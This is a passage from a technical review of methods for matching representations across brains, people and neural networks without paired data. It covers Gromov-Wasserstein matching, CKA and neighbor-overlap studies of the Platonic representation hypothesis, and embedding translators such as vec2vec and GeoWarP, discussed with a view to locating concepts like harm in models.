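| Unpaired rotation | none | 2.70 | 0.780 |
| Paired linear regression | up to 485 | 3.15 | 0.772 |
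| Paired rotation | up to 485 | 1.68 | 0.882 |

Unpaired matching found the right photograph 78% of the time, about ten percentage points less than a rotation fitted to pairs. Unpaired matching did slightly better than an ordinary linear map fitted to the same pairs, presumably because 485 pairs are too few to accurately estimate a map that can stretch space as well as rotate it.

The Gromov-Wasserstein result rose from 1.1% to 46.5% when the researchers gave the method cleaned responses, so it depends heavily on the representation. The search may not explain all of the method's remaining disadvantage against Dar's procedure, because Gromov-Wasserstein matched the 515 test responses directly, while Dar's procedure could learn from thousands of other photographs.

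### Why some people matched better than others

The rotations between persons 1 and 2 were nearly perfect, but both matched person 5 less well. Noise doesn't seem to explain this, because person 5's responses were much more consistent across viewings than person 3's, yet person 2 matched person 3 better (mean rank 1.23) than person 5 (4.56) in the final version of the analysis. Either person 5's representations have a somewhat different shape, or the search found a worse rotation. Fitting a paired rotation to persons 2 and 5 would help to tell which.

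The search certainly could go wrong, which is why Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used cycle consistency to choose among ten candidate rotations for each of the 56 ordered pairs of people. They measured the agreement between two rotations A and B of d dimensions by

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}(A^\top B),$$

which is 1 if the rotations are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Ten candidates for each of 56 pairs allow $10^{56}$ combinations. The researchers therefore started from a random selection, changed one choice at a time to raise the average agreement, and repeated this from 100 random starts. When they ran the whole selection 100 times, 63 runs chose the same 56 rotations, and the accuracy was about 0.78 in every run. They kept the same candidates throughout, however, so a new set of candidates could give a less stable result.

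They then replaced the 56 rotations with eight, one for each person, which map everyone's responses into a common space. Accuracy rose to 0.82 and the mean rank improved to 2.11, probably because errors in the separate rotations partly cancel out. Leaving out any one person gave an accuracy between 0.80 and 0.85. With only eight people, though, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 0.73 to 0.91.

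The common space also let the researchers use a tool fitted to one brain on another. They trained a decoder to predict a person's voxel responses from that person's position in the common space, then gave it another person's position. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.35 with the measured responses, compared with 0.43 when the decoder used the person's own data. Carrying a probe for harm from one model to another would require this kind of transfer, although predicting voxels is a different task from recognizing a concept.

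### Some brain areas match and others don't

In *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations*, Takeda, Abe and colleagues (2025) had earlier applied Gromov-Wasserstein matching to the same 515 photographs. They split the eight people into two groups of four, averaged the similarity matrices within each group, and matched one brain area at a time. The table gives averages over ten splits.

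| Brain area | Same photograph | Same category |
|---|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex | 21% | 37% |
| Posterior ventral temporal cortex | 11% | 41% |
| Anterior ventral temporal cortex | 11% | 42% |
| Parahippocampal place area | 6.2% | 34% |
| Retrosplenial cortex | 0.5% | 20% |
| Medial temporal lobe | 0.5% | 20% |
| Chance | 0.2% | 18.7% |

Many errors were near misses, such as matching a dining table with a chair. Matching in the ventral temporal areas, which are further along the visual pathway than the primary visual cortex, was less accurate for individual photographs but slightly more accurate for categories. In the retrosplenial cortex, matching was no better than chance, even though the two groups' similarity matrices were moderately correlated. Takeda and colleagues suggest that this area and the medial temporal lobe may differ more from person to person because they combine many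 kinds of information and depend more on context.

Recordings from mice gave clearer results, perhaps because the electrodes were inside the brain and each group averaged 16 animals. Matching 118 images between two groups of mice succeeded for 94% of images when both groups' recordings came from the primary visual cortex. It succeeded for only 2% between the primary visual cortex of one group and a neighboring visual area of the other, although the similarity matrices had a correlation of 0.53. Someone matching two neural networks could well have a similar problem choosing which layers to compare.

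Takeda and colleagues found the results for single individuals too unreliable to use. This makes the later success with individuals more impressive and suggests that it was due in large part to the cleaned responses.

### Color and the effect of one missing distinction

Similarity ratings don't require a brain scanner, but collecting enough of them takes a lot of work. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) asked 426 people with typical color vision and 257 color-blind people how similar various colors looked. The 93 colors make 4,371 pairs, counting each color paired with itself, and nobody rated more than 162 of them, so the researchers combined the ratings of 128 people at a time and used Gromov-Wasserstein to match the groups. The table combines their results with those of *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences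 between the color similarity structures*, which used two language models' ratings of the same colors.

| Systems compared | Correlation of similarity matrices | Colors matched |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups with typical vision | 0.88 | 51% |
| Two color-blind groups | 0.91 | 57% |
| Typical vision and color-blind | 0.66 | 3.8% |
| Typical vision and GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| Typical vision and GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
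| Color-blind and GPT-4 | 0.67 | 1.1% |

GPT-4 is not necessarily closer to people than people are to one another. The comparison with GPT-4 used the ratings of all 426 people with typical vision, which are less noisy than the ratings of 128 people. Many of the errors between human groups were small, since the correct color was among the top five candidates 94% of the time. GPT-4 gave its ratings as answers to questions about color codes, so the result applies to those answers, and its internal representations could be organized differently.

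The failure to match the colors of people with typical vision to those of color-blind people matters more for values. Most of the color-blind participants probably had trouble telling red from green, and their ratings placed reddish and greenish colors close together, but the rest of the structure looked similar. Only 3.8% of all colors matched correctly, and the correct color was among the top five only 11.7% of the time, so the errors extended well beyond reds and greens. Kawakita and colleagues think the local difference probably caused the whole matching to fail.

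That could happen because color has few dimensions and is close to symmetric. Colors can be arranged roughly in a circle, and rotating the circle changes few of the distances within it, so a small distortion may make a wrong rotation fit best. Photographs vary in many more ways, which may be why two people's responses to them could be matched well at a correlation of about 0.6, while matching colors failed almost completely at 0.66. This also agrees with the theory of Goldwasser and colleagues, in which matching requires less common ground when the structure is richer.

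Kawakita and colleagues regard matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experience of red. They also don't conclude from the GPT-4 result that language models experience color.

### Objects that match only by category

Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, compared people with 27 vision models on 1,854 everyday objects. The human data consisted of 4.7 million judgments in which a participant picked the odd one out of three objects. Some models had learned from images alone, some from images with category labels, and the CLIP models from images with captions. The table describes the best models of each kind, based on the matching with the lowest Gromov-Wasserstein distance found.

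| Training data | Correlation with people | Same object | Same category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with captions (CLIP) | about 0.5 | about 20% | about 50% |
| Images with category labels | about 0.4 | about 10% | over 40% |
| Images alone | about 0.4 | chance | chance, about 15% |

Random guessing would correctly match about one object in 1,854, so 20% is a strong result. Models trained on people's words or categories matched people's judgments better than models trained on images alone, even though the correlations barely differed. The task may have favored the first group, because picking the odd one out encourages people to think about what objects are, and images alone give a model less information about that than about how objects look.

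Most of the models trained with labels or captions did much worse than the best ones. Their lowest-cost matching was close to chance, even though other runs of the same search had matched around 10% of the objects correctly at a higher cost. Distortion also gave a less accurate matching the lower cost in the three-point example. Takahashi and colleagues could identify the better runs only because they knew the correct matching.

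Some models trained on images alone reached about 25% on categories when the researchers chose the best run in this way. A separate analysis grouped each model's representations into clusters and compared them with human categories such as animals, tools and vehicles. Several models trained on images alone did about as well on this test as models trained with labels. These image-only models had apparently learned something like the human categories, but the unpaired search couldn't identify which cluster was which. A model could likewise contain a usable concept of harm that unpaired matching fails to find.

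### What people have in common before the matching starts

The eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset have the same kind of visual system, and they viewed photographs from one collection in the same scanner. Experiments on languages show that the source of the data can matter a lot, since matching English with Spanish failed when the texts were of different kinds. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also gave every person an encoder with the same design and training objective, which they acknowledge may have contributed to the similarity they found.

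They also compared brains with neural networks, which have less in common than two brains do. They fitted maps from four models to each person's cleaned responses, with the thousands of photographs that person had seen serving as pairs. The best map that preserved angles and distances identified 29% of the test photographs correctly, and a more flexible linear map identified 51%. Matching two people's brains in the common space reached 82% without any pairs. A model can therefore contain much of the information in a person's visual responses but arrange it differently, and matching without pairs depends on that arrangement.

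Matching moral concepts would raise difficulties that mostly don't arise with photographs and colors. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues say it is unclear whether their result extends to higher-level cognitive tasks, and the chance-level matching in the retrosplenial cortex and medial temporal lobe is some reason to doubt that it does. Some of the tasks Thual and colleagues used involved emotions and understanding other people's minds, but everyone did the same tasks. Kawakita and colleagues propose using their method on emotions and the meanings of concepts. They estimate that matching individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person for the 93 colors. Rating every pair of 1,000 moral situations would take about 500,000.

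Researchers could run a similar experiment on values by asking two groups who disagree about, say, whether euthanasia harms the patient to rate how alike various situations are. They could then match the two groups' ratings without using known pairs of situations. If moral concepts behave like colors, this disagreement could also spoil the matching of concepts on which the groups agree, such as theft or betrayal. Moral situations probably differ in many more ways than colors do, which should make the matching more robust, but only an experiment could show whether that is enough.

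## Measurements of how alike independently trained models are

When unpaired matching fails, as it did between people with typical and color-blind vision, it can be hard to tell whether the two systems share too little geometry or the search went wrong. Researchers who know which items correspond can skip the search and measure the shared geometry directly. They have done this for hundreds of pairs of neural networks, mostly to test a claim from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024).

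The Platonic representation hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, their representations converge toward a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. Pictures and sentences would be two kinds of shadow of the same world. Huh and colleagues suggest that this convergence could let people find maps between systems without paired data.

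They give several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks have a better chance of reaching the best representation, and training tends to favor simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealized world in which every picture and every sentence preserves all the information about the event behind it. In that world, a learner that judges whether two observations occur close together gives each pair a similarity that equals, up to a constant, the co-occurrence measure that skip-gram compresses for words. This measure then depends only on the underlying events, so a learner of pictures and a learner of text learn the same similarity matrix.

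Real pictures and sentences leave out information. An anonymous reviewer asked how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Consent would be about as hard to show in a picture. Huh and colleagues accept that two models cannot fully converge if their inputs carry different information.

### Two ways to score similarity

Huh and colleagues relied on neighbor overlap. For each item i, list its k nearest neighbors in each system, $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$, and take the share that the two lists have in common. The score is the average over all n items:

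$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using ten neighbors. Models that did well on more of 19 other visual tasks had more similar representations. Next they gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, and kept the highest score from any pair of layers. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors agreed with those of the vision models. The overlap reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbors out of ten, where chance is about 0.01. They left open whether this reflects weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

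The main alternative is CKA. If $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ are the similarity matrices of the two systems after centering, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2\ \sum_{i,j}\bar L_{ij}^2}}.$$

CKA treats each model's table of similarities between items as one long list of numbers and computes the cosine between the two lists, so every pair of items affects the score, however unrelated the items are. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with CKA, and they argue that it may not matter exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates.

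It may well matter for unpaired matching. The numerator of the CKA formula is the quantity that Grave and colleagues' simplified objective maximizes, evaluated at the correct pairing, and the denominator is the same for every pairing. A method of that kind therefore in effect searches for the pairing with the highest CKA, so it is not surprising that CKA helps predict whether matching will succeed.

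### Scores that rise with the size of the model

Larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

One factor that affects CKA is width, the number of values in each representation. For unrelated representations of width d, the expected CKA on n items grows roughly as d/n while d is small compared with n. Two 1,024-by-1,024 tables of random numbers have a CKA of about 0.5. Neighbor overlap mostly avoids this problem because its chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width.

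The other is depth. Comparing two models with 32 layers each gives 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be well above their average. Deeper models have more pairs, so their highest chance score tends to be higher.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a procedure called null calibration. They shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one, compute the score for every pair of layers, and keep the highest. After a few hundred shuffles they have a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

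$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

For example, a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 falls to 0.20, while a neighbor overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 falls only to 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same Wikipedia pictures for each pair. CKA's correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after the correction. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbors but not on how far apart the items are, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

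Unpaired matching requires much more than passing such a test. A corrected score above zero means the correct pairing scores higher than about 95% of random pairings. Matching succeeds only if the correct pairing scores higher than every other pairing, including those that swap only a few similar items.

### Larger test sets

In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbor of a car may be the only other car. Two models can then agree because the set contains no closer match. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by keeping the original 1,024 items as queries and looking for their neighbors in much larger collections. There, the nearest neighbor may be a car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption that names the same make of car for a language model.

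With 15 million items, the overlap between pictures and text for ten neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbor for every twelve queries. That is still thousands of times the chance level, but most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger collections. The overlap between pictures and text was also stable when the number of neighbors was always 1% of the collection. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Gröger and colleagues use "local" for the same scale that Koepke and colleagues call "coarse".

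Koepke and colleagues then used photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into categories, with generated captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions improved the agreement between vision and language models, but only up to 100–250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't explain the whole gap. The agreement was 83–92% of that between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by the rank correlation of all the distances. CKA was higher because three directions accounted for 80% of its weight, so it mostly measured agreement on the broadest groupings.

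Within single categories, however, the rank correlation reached 77–85% of its value for two vision models. That fits poorly with the idea that the models share coarse structure but not fine structure.

Results for models of the same kind are more relevant to finding the concept of harm in a language model, since one could match that model with another language model. Six language models from different families ordered the captions within a category almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Those captions describe objects in photographs, and the correlations might be lower for moral situations. Still, two language models evidently share much finer geometry than either shares with a vision model.

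### Same neighbors, different distances

Neighbor overlap covers only nearby items and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA covers all items and uses their similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separates these two differences. Its global measure that ignores exact distances is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items into one network. The measure counts how many links two models' trees share.

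After null calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with capability. You et al. conclude that relations between items converge globally as well as locally.

They then counted each shared neighbor or link at less than full weight if the two models disagreed about its length:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A-\log D_B|}{t}\right)$$

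$D_A$ and $D_B$ are the two distances after rescaling, and t sets the tolerance. With t = 0.1, a distance that differs by 10% counts for 0.39. The average neighbor overlap fell to 86% of its original value with t = 1, to 39% with t = 0.1 and to 6% with t = 0.01. The figures for trees were similar. Any mismatch causes some decline, as You and colleagues acknowledge, but the rise in overlap with capability also flattened.

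All three figures are close to what an average mismatch of about 16% would produce, if small mismatches are more common than large ones. In the earlier example with three points, mismatches of similar size (20% and 15%) were enough to make the wrong matching fit better than the correct one.

An invented example with four items shows how good the scores can be when this happens.

| Distance between | Model A | Model B |
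|---|---|---|
| theft and robbery | 1 | 2 |
| gift and donation | 2 | 1 |
| either crime and either present | 10 | 10 |

Each item has the same nearest neighbor in both models, so the overlap for one neighbor is a perfect 1. CKA is above 0.999 because the large distance between crimes and presents dominates it. Yet a method that compares distances will match theft and robbery in model A with gift and donation in model B, because that matching has a mismatch of 0 and the correct one has a mismatch of 2. Comparing only which items are neighbors also fails, because each model then consists of two linked pairs with nothing to tell them apart. More items would usually remove the ambiguity, as glass did among the four substances, but neither neighbor overlap nor CKA shows whether they have.

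### Which of these findings conflict

In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the studies disagree mostly because they use criteria of different strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. Two models that agree on all distances between items must agree on the order of those distances, and two that agree on the order must agree on every item's neighbors, but the reverse does not hold. The Platonic hypothesis amounts to agreement on all distances, while the first evidence for it was agreement on neighbors, one of the weakest criteria.

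Seen this way, several of the findings are compatible. Gröger and colleagues found little global convergence in distances and similarities, while You and colleagues found global convergence in links. The collapse that Koepke and colleagues report is also partly a change of scale, because the ten nearest of 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024. Shi and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of images multiplied the overlap by about 0.67 for a vision model and a language model, 0.86 for two vision models, and 0.99 for two training runs of the same small language model. Overlap due to chance would halve with each doubling. So the change of scale does not hide the difference between kinds of models. The two runs of one language model agreed almost as well on fine distinctions as on coarse ones, which is encouraging.

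The claim about trees is weaker than it appears because most of the agreement is about nearest neighbors. The tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbor, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. The remaining links, which join separate groups, agreed more often than chance, but no trend with model size has been established.

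Findings on null calibration conflict. Shi and colleagues applied null calibration to CKA in four families of language models and measured the rank correlation between CKA and model size.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

They argue that the correction can remove or reverse a trend. The threshold comes from the highest shuffled score in any pair of layers, which tends to come from layers whose representations vary along many directions. These may not be the layers that agree best. For example, the best pair of layers might score 0.30 in a small model and 0.40 in a large one, when chance alone would give this pair 0.05 in both. If another pair has a chance level of 0.10 in the small model and 0.30 in the large one, the corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.14,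 and the large model appears to agree less.

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. That seems fair, although two of the families have only three models each. The trends can also depend on a step that clips extreme values. Omitting it for the middle layers of BLOOMZ changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbor overlap from 0.84 to −0.92.

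Studies also disagree on whether better language models still agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent models no longer follow this trend on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the trend as limited to neighbor overlap. But Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced much of the disagreement to the captions. In November they reported a correlation of 0.66 between 21 language models' scores on a knowledge test and their overlap with a vision model on detailed captions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 after they cut those captions to a tenth of their length, but it was 0.46 on the noisy Wikipedia captions. They measured overlap using ten neighbors among 1,024 items, so this trend also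 concerns coarse agreement.

How alike two particular models are now matters more for matching them than the trend does. Herbst and colleagues found overlaps above 0.3 between vision and language models on good captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

### How training affects distances

Shi and colleagues also studied two simple kinds of model in which they could work out why distances agree or don't. In one, two learners estimate the same relation between items but use different training objectives. With unlimited data, both learners rank all distances in the same order, but the second compresses the longer ones. At one setting, squared distances of 1 and 2 in the first learner become 1.26 and 1.73 in the second.

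If the distances in real models differed only in size and not in order, a matching method could compare the order alone. Shi and colleagues tested this on 136 pairs of vision and language models. A fit that allowed any order-preserving stretch explained only about 0.1% more of the difference than a straight-line fit did, so the order of distances also differs between these models.

The other kind of model is a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. Without further constraints, distances did not match closely in any of 48 pairs of training runs, however much data was used, because each run kept traces of its random starting point. With a standard penalty on large weights, distances reliably matched closely from about 4,000 examples. Real networks are far more complicated, but this is a reason not to assume that an arbitrary model will have a familiar geometry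 just because it performs well and was trained on plenty of data.

### What an average can hide

All of these scores are averages over many items, so a single concept barely affects them. Suppose 10 of 1,024 test items involve consent. If two models have none of their neighbors in common for those ten items but half in common for each of the rest, the overlap is 0.495 instead of 0.5.

Researchers could report the overlap for cases of harm separately, since they compute it item by item anyway, but even this could mislead. The nearest neighbors of a report about a surgeon who removed a healthy kidney may all be other reports about kidney surgery. The report could have the same ten neighbors in two models even if only one model represents the difference between removing a healthy kidney and a diseased one. A better test would check whether both models separate, in corresponding ways, pairs of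 texts that differ in harm and in as little else as possible. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) likewise distinguishes when entire spaces agree from how concepts are arranged inside them.

A concept can also lie outside the part of the representation that produces the score. Herbst and colleagues kept only the directions along which each model's representations varied most. About 100 directions preserved most of the agreement between vision and language models, although the language models' representations had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions. Consent varies little across a set of captioned photographs, so dropping the other directions could remove it without lowering the score.

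### Similar structure and what it is about

Landau and Keren (July 2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even perfect scores for every item would not establish what the representations are about. They draw on what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If an internal state becomes active when a dog is present, and also when there is a horse in poor light, it might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and always be right. A second system with exactly the same pattern of activity has the same ambiguity, so comparing the two cannot resolve it.

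The objection applies to value-relevant concepts. Two language models that learned from human writing might have identical geometry because both represent what people would call harmful rather than harm itself.

One reply is that meaning depends on structure. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) argue in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that a vector carries semantic information only through its relations to the other vectors in the space. If they are right, models that share these relations share much of their meaning. They still reject the Platonic conclusion, because the common structure could come from the training algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. For current models, a human source would be useful, since the aim is to find human concepts. But this reply does little to help distinguish very similar concepts, such as "harmful" and "what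 people would call harmful".

A better reply starts from Landau and Keren's own suggestion. On the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, what a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it to succeed at its tasks, and a system can acquire such uses through learning as well as evolution. Researchers can test how a model uses a representation by changing it and observing what the model does. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) found that vectors defined by their effect on a model's output also have similar geometry across models, and that a vector rotated from one model can steer another. This is evidence that the models share functions as well as structure.

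One could use the earlier example of an unnoticed poisoning to test what a supposed direction for harm represents. The test would be to change the direction and see whether the model changes its answer about the victim's health or only its prediction of what the neighbors will say.

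## Experiments that translate between models without pairs

A high similarity score helps someone find a concept only if a search can use the shared geometry without knowing the pairs. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested whether a search can do this between text models and, in the harder case, between images and text.

### Translating text embeddings

Jha and colleagues developed *vec2vec* with data theft in mind. A thief might have a company's stored text embeddings but neither the texts nor the model that produced them. If the thief can translate the embeddings into the space of a familiar model, existing tools can recover part of the text.

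Jha and colleagues used the adversarial translator described earlier, in which small networks map embeddings into a shared space and out again. For each model, they used a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia, and no passage appeared in both sets. They tested each translation by checking whether the closest of 8,192 embeddings in the target space belonged to the same text.

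Five models give twenty directions of translation. Six of these are easy because they run between three models based on the same kind of network, BERT, whose embeddings picked out the right text at least 99% of the time without translation. In the other 14 directions, untranslated embeddings did no better than chance, while *vec2vec* found the right text 82% to 100% of the time. The average cosine similarity between translated and true embeddings was 0.92 in the best of the twenty directions.

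Without the penalty on changes to pairwise relationships, the accuracy of translation from one model (GTE) to another (GTR) fell from 91% to zero. This fits the earlier argument that neither the discriminators nor cycle consistency can rule out a swap. Removing cycle consistency lowered accuracy just as much.

Accuracy also depended on the kind of text. With translators trained on Wikipedia passages, Jha and colleagues found the right hospital record only 1% to 60% of the time in the 14 harder directions. This is probably partly because hospital records resemble one another more than Wikipedia passages do, which makes the right one harder to find. But someone looking for the concept of consent would face a similar problem, since texts about consent are a small and unusual part of most collections. Accuracy in translating to and from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, ranged from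 0% to 72%.

These figures all come from the best of several training runs. In a separate check, Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators between two related models and 15 between two unrelated ones, with the same limit on training time. Fourteen of the runs between related models reached 80% accuracy, compared with only three between unrelated models. Each full run took between one and seven days on a graphics processor.

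Schnaus and colleagues, who developed GeoWarP, later reran *vec2vec* on ten directions and averaged the runs instead of picking the best one. The average FOSCTTM was 0.41, where 0.5 is chance. The average seems fairer than the best result because someone without pairs couldn't tell which run was best.

### The same translation with a linear map

Dar suspected that the map between text embedding models is simple enough to make adversarial training unnecessary. His *mini-vec2vec* matches cluster centers, then fits a linear map kept close to a rotation. It needs 60,000 sentences instead of two million, including those set aside for testing, and finishes in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

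| Direction | No translation | *vec2vec*, best run | *mini-vec2vec*, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to E5 (both BERT) | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| Stella to GTR | 0% | 100% | 96% |
| GTE to GTR | 0% | 91% | 98% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 98% |
| E5 to GTR | 0% | 82% | 96% |

Accuracy was at least 96% in all twenty directions and barely varied between runs. So these models differ by little more than a rotation, and a search can find that rotation without pairs. This is the best evidence so far that unpaired matching can work between language models.

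The experiment has two limits. First, developers train embedding models specifically to place texts with similar meanings close together. The inner layers of a chatbot aren't trained to do this, so their geometry may agree less well across models. Second, the two sets of sentences were random halves of one collection, and the experiments on human languages showed that matching can fail badly when the two sides contain different kinds of text.

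Dar's search often settled on a worse map for GTR and GTE until he raised the number of clusters from 20 to 30, though even the worse maps found the right sentence about 90% of the time. When Schnaus and colleagues reran his method from GTR to GTE, however, the correct text had an average rank of 20.6, and the results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 36.5.

### Matching pictures with class names

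Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tackled a smaller problem with systems that differ more from each other. For each class, such as cats, they averaged a vision model's embeddings of all the pictures and, separately, a language model's embeddings of several phrases that name the class. This gives one point per class in each system. The task is to match each picture point to the right name.

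Ten classes allow about 3.6 million matchings, few enough to check every one. For most of the models tested, the matching with the lowest Gromov-Wasserstein cost was more accurate than chance, which is 10%. The best vision models, from the DINOv2 family, which learns from images alone, reached 80% accuracy on one set of photographs (CIFAR-10) and 100% on another with the same ten classes.

Nearly optimal matchings were much less useful than the best ones. In one ten-class problem, the best matching had an objective value of 0.32 (lower is better) and got every class right. A standard approximate solver averaged 0.55, compared with 1.81 for random matchings, but got only 38% of the classes right.

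Accuracy fell as the number of classes grew, although some sets of up to about 40 classes still matched well. The researchers picked those sets because their classes had similar geometry in both systems. Picking them required the correct matching, so someone without pairs could not do this and would have to match whatever classes the problem contained.

The averaging also relied on labels, since someone had sorted the pictures into classes. In a final experiment, the researchers replaced the classes with clusters that an algorithm found in the unsorted pictures, and gave each cluster the class name it matched. The best combination of models put 51% of CIFAR-10 pictures in the right class without using any labeled pictures.

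They consider blind matching highly unlikely to succeed for abstract concepts such as freedom of speech, which appear in text but rarely in pictures.

### Matching individual pictures and captions

GeoWarP, from October 2026, matches whole collections instead of classes. Schnaus and colleagues tested seven vision models with three language models. They randomly split MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and gave the vision model the pictures from one half and the language model the captions from the other. No picture's own caption was in the data, so the method could not succeed by recovering hidden pairs. The test used about 40,000 new photographs and their captions.

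| Method | Pairs used | Average FOSCTTM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | none | 0.5 |
| *mini-vec2vec* | none | 0.223 |
| GeoWarP | none | 0.154 |
| GeoWarP, pictures and captions from different collections | none | 0.236 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 0.0006 |

For a typical photograph, GeoWarP therefore places about 6,200 captions closer than the correct one, while CLIP places about 24 closer. GeoWarP has clearly found some structure, but it is still far from able to identify individual pictures.

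In the test with different collections, the captions were paragraphs about other photographs. The result matters because this setup is closer to how someone would use the method. Most of the decline came from one of the three language models, and the other two did about as well as before.

The alignment matches the scene and the broad category but not the details. A photograph of a red bus outside a station might land among captions about street traffic, but no closer to the ones that mention a red bus. This is enough for some classification. When Schnaus and colleagues mapped pictures into the language model's space and chose the nearest class name, they got 47.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures right on average, where chance is 10%. With 100 classes, the correct name was among the top five 30.1% of the time on one set of pictures and 26.5% on another, where chance is 5%.

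They also found that the centers of clusters agreed much better between pictures and captions than the items within a cluster did. By most of their measures, ten directions in each space accounted for most of the agreement. Ignoring all differences among items with a cosine similarity above 0.6 hardly changed the overall agreement, so the exact arrangement of very similar items contributes little to it.

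### What a few pairs add

GeoWarP can also use known pairs when it matches clusters and when it refines the map. Schnaus and colleagues compared it with seven methods that need pairs, using one vision model and one language model that match unusually well. With up to 20 pairs, GeoWarP's FOSCTTM was 14 to 28 times lower than the best competitor's. With 20 pairs, it equaled or beat five of the seven competitors given 1,000. The competitors needed 100 to 500 pairs to match GeoWarP's results with none, except for one that did not match them with any number of pairs tested.

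These ratios show how much unpaired data help someone who has few pairs. An experiment on generating pictures shows more clearly how much pairs help GeoWarP itself. The researchers trained an image generator without any text, used GeoWarP to translate captions into its space, and had another model answer questions about whether each picture showed what the caption described. On MS COCO captions, the share of correct answers rose from 59% with no pairs to 62% with one, 67% with ten and 69% with 100. A system trained on tens of millions of pairs scored 85%. The first few pairs recover some of the missing detail, but additional pairs help less.

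### When matching is likely to succeed

Schnaus and colleagues next applied GeoWarP to 14 combinations of data, mostly from the sciences. CKA explained 69% of the variation in GeoWarP's success, as measured by FOSCTTM. Half of the combinations appear below.

| What was matched | CKA | FOSCTTM |
|---|---|---|
| Crystals, in two models of how atoms interact | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Text passages, in two text models | 0.66 | 0.00 |
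| Photographs, in two people's brain responses | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Tumor tissue, by appearance and by gene activity | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Cells, by gene activity and by DNA accessibility | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Cells, by gene activity and by surface proteins | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Galaxies, by image and by light spectrum | 0.18 | 0.57 |

A low CKA predicted failure well. All six combinations with a CKA of 0.25 or less ended up close to chance. A high CKA was less informative. Three combinations in the table have a CKA between 0.62 and 0.66, but their results range from perfect to poor. The combination with the highest CKA, 0.96, had a mediocre result that varied a lot between runs.

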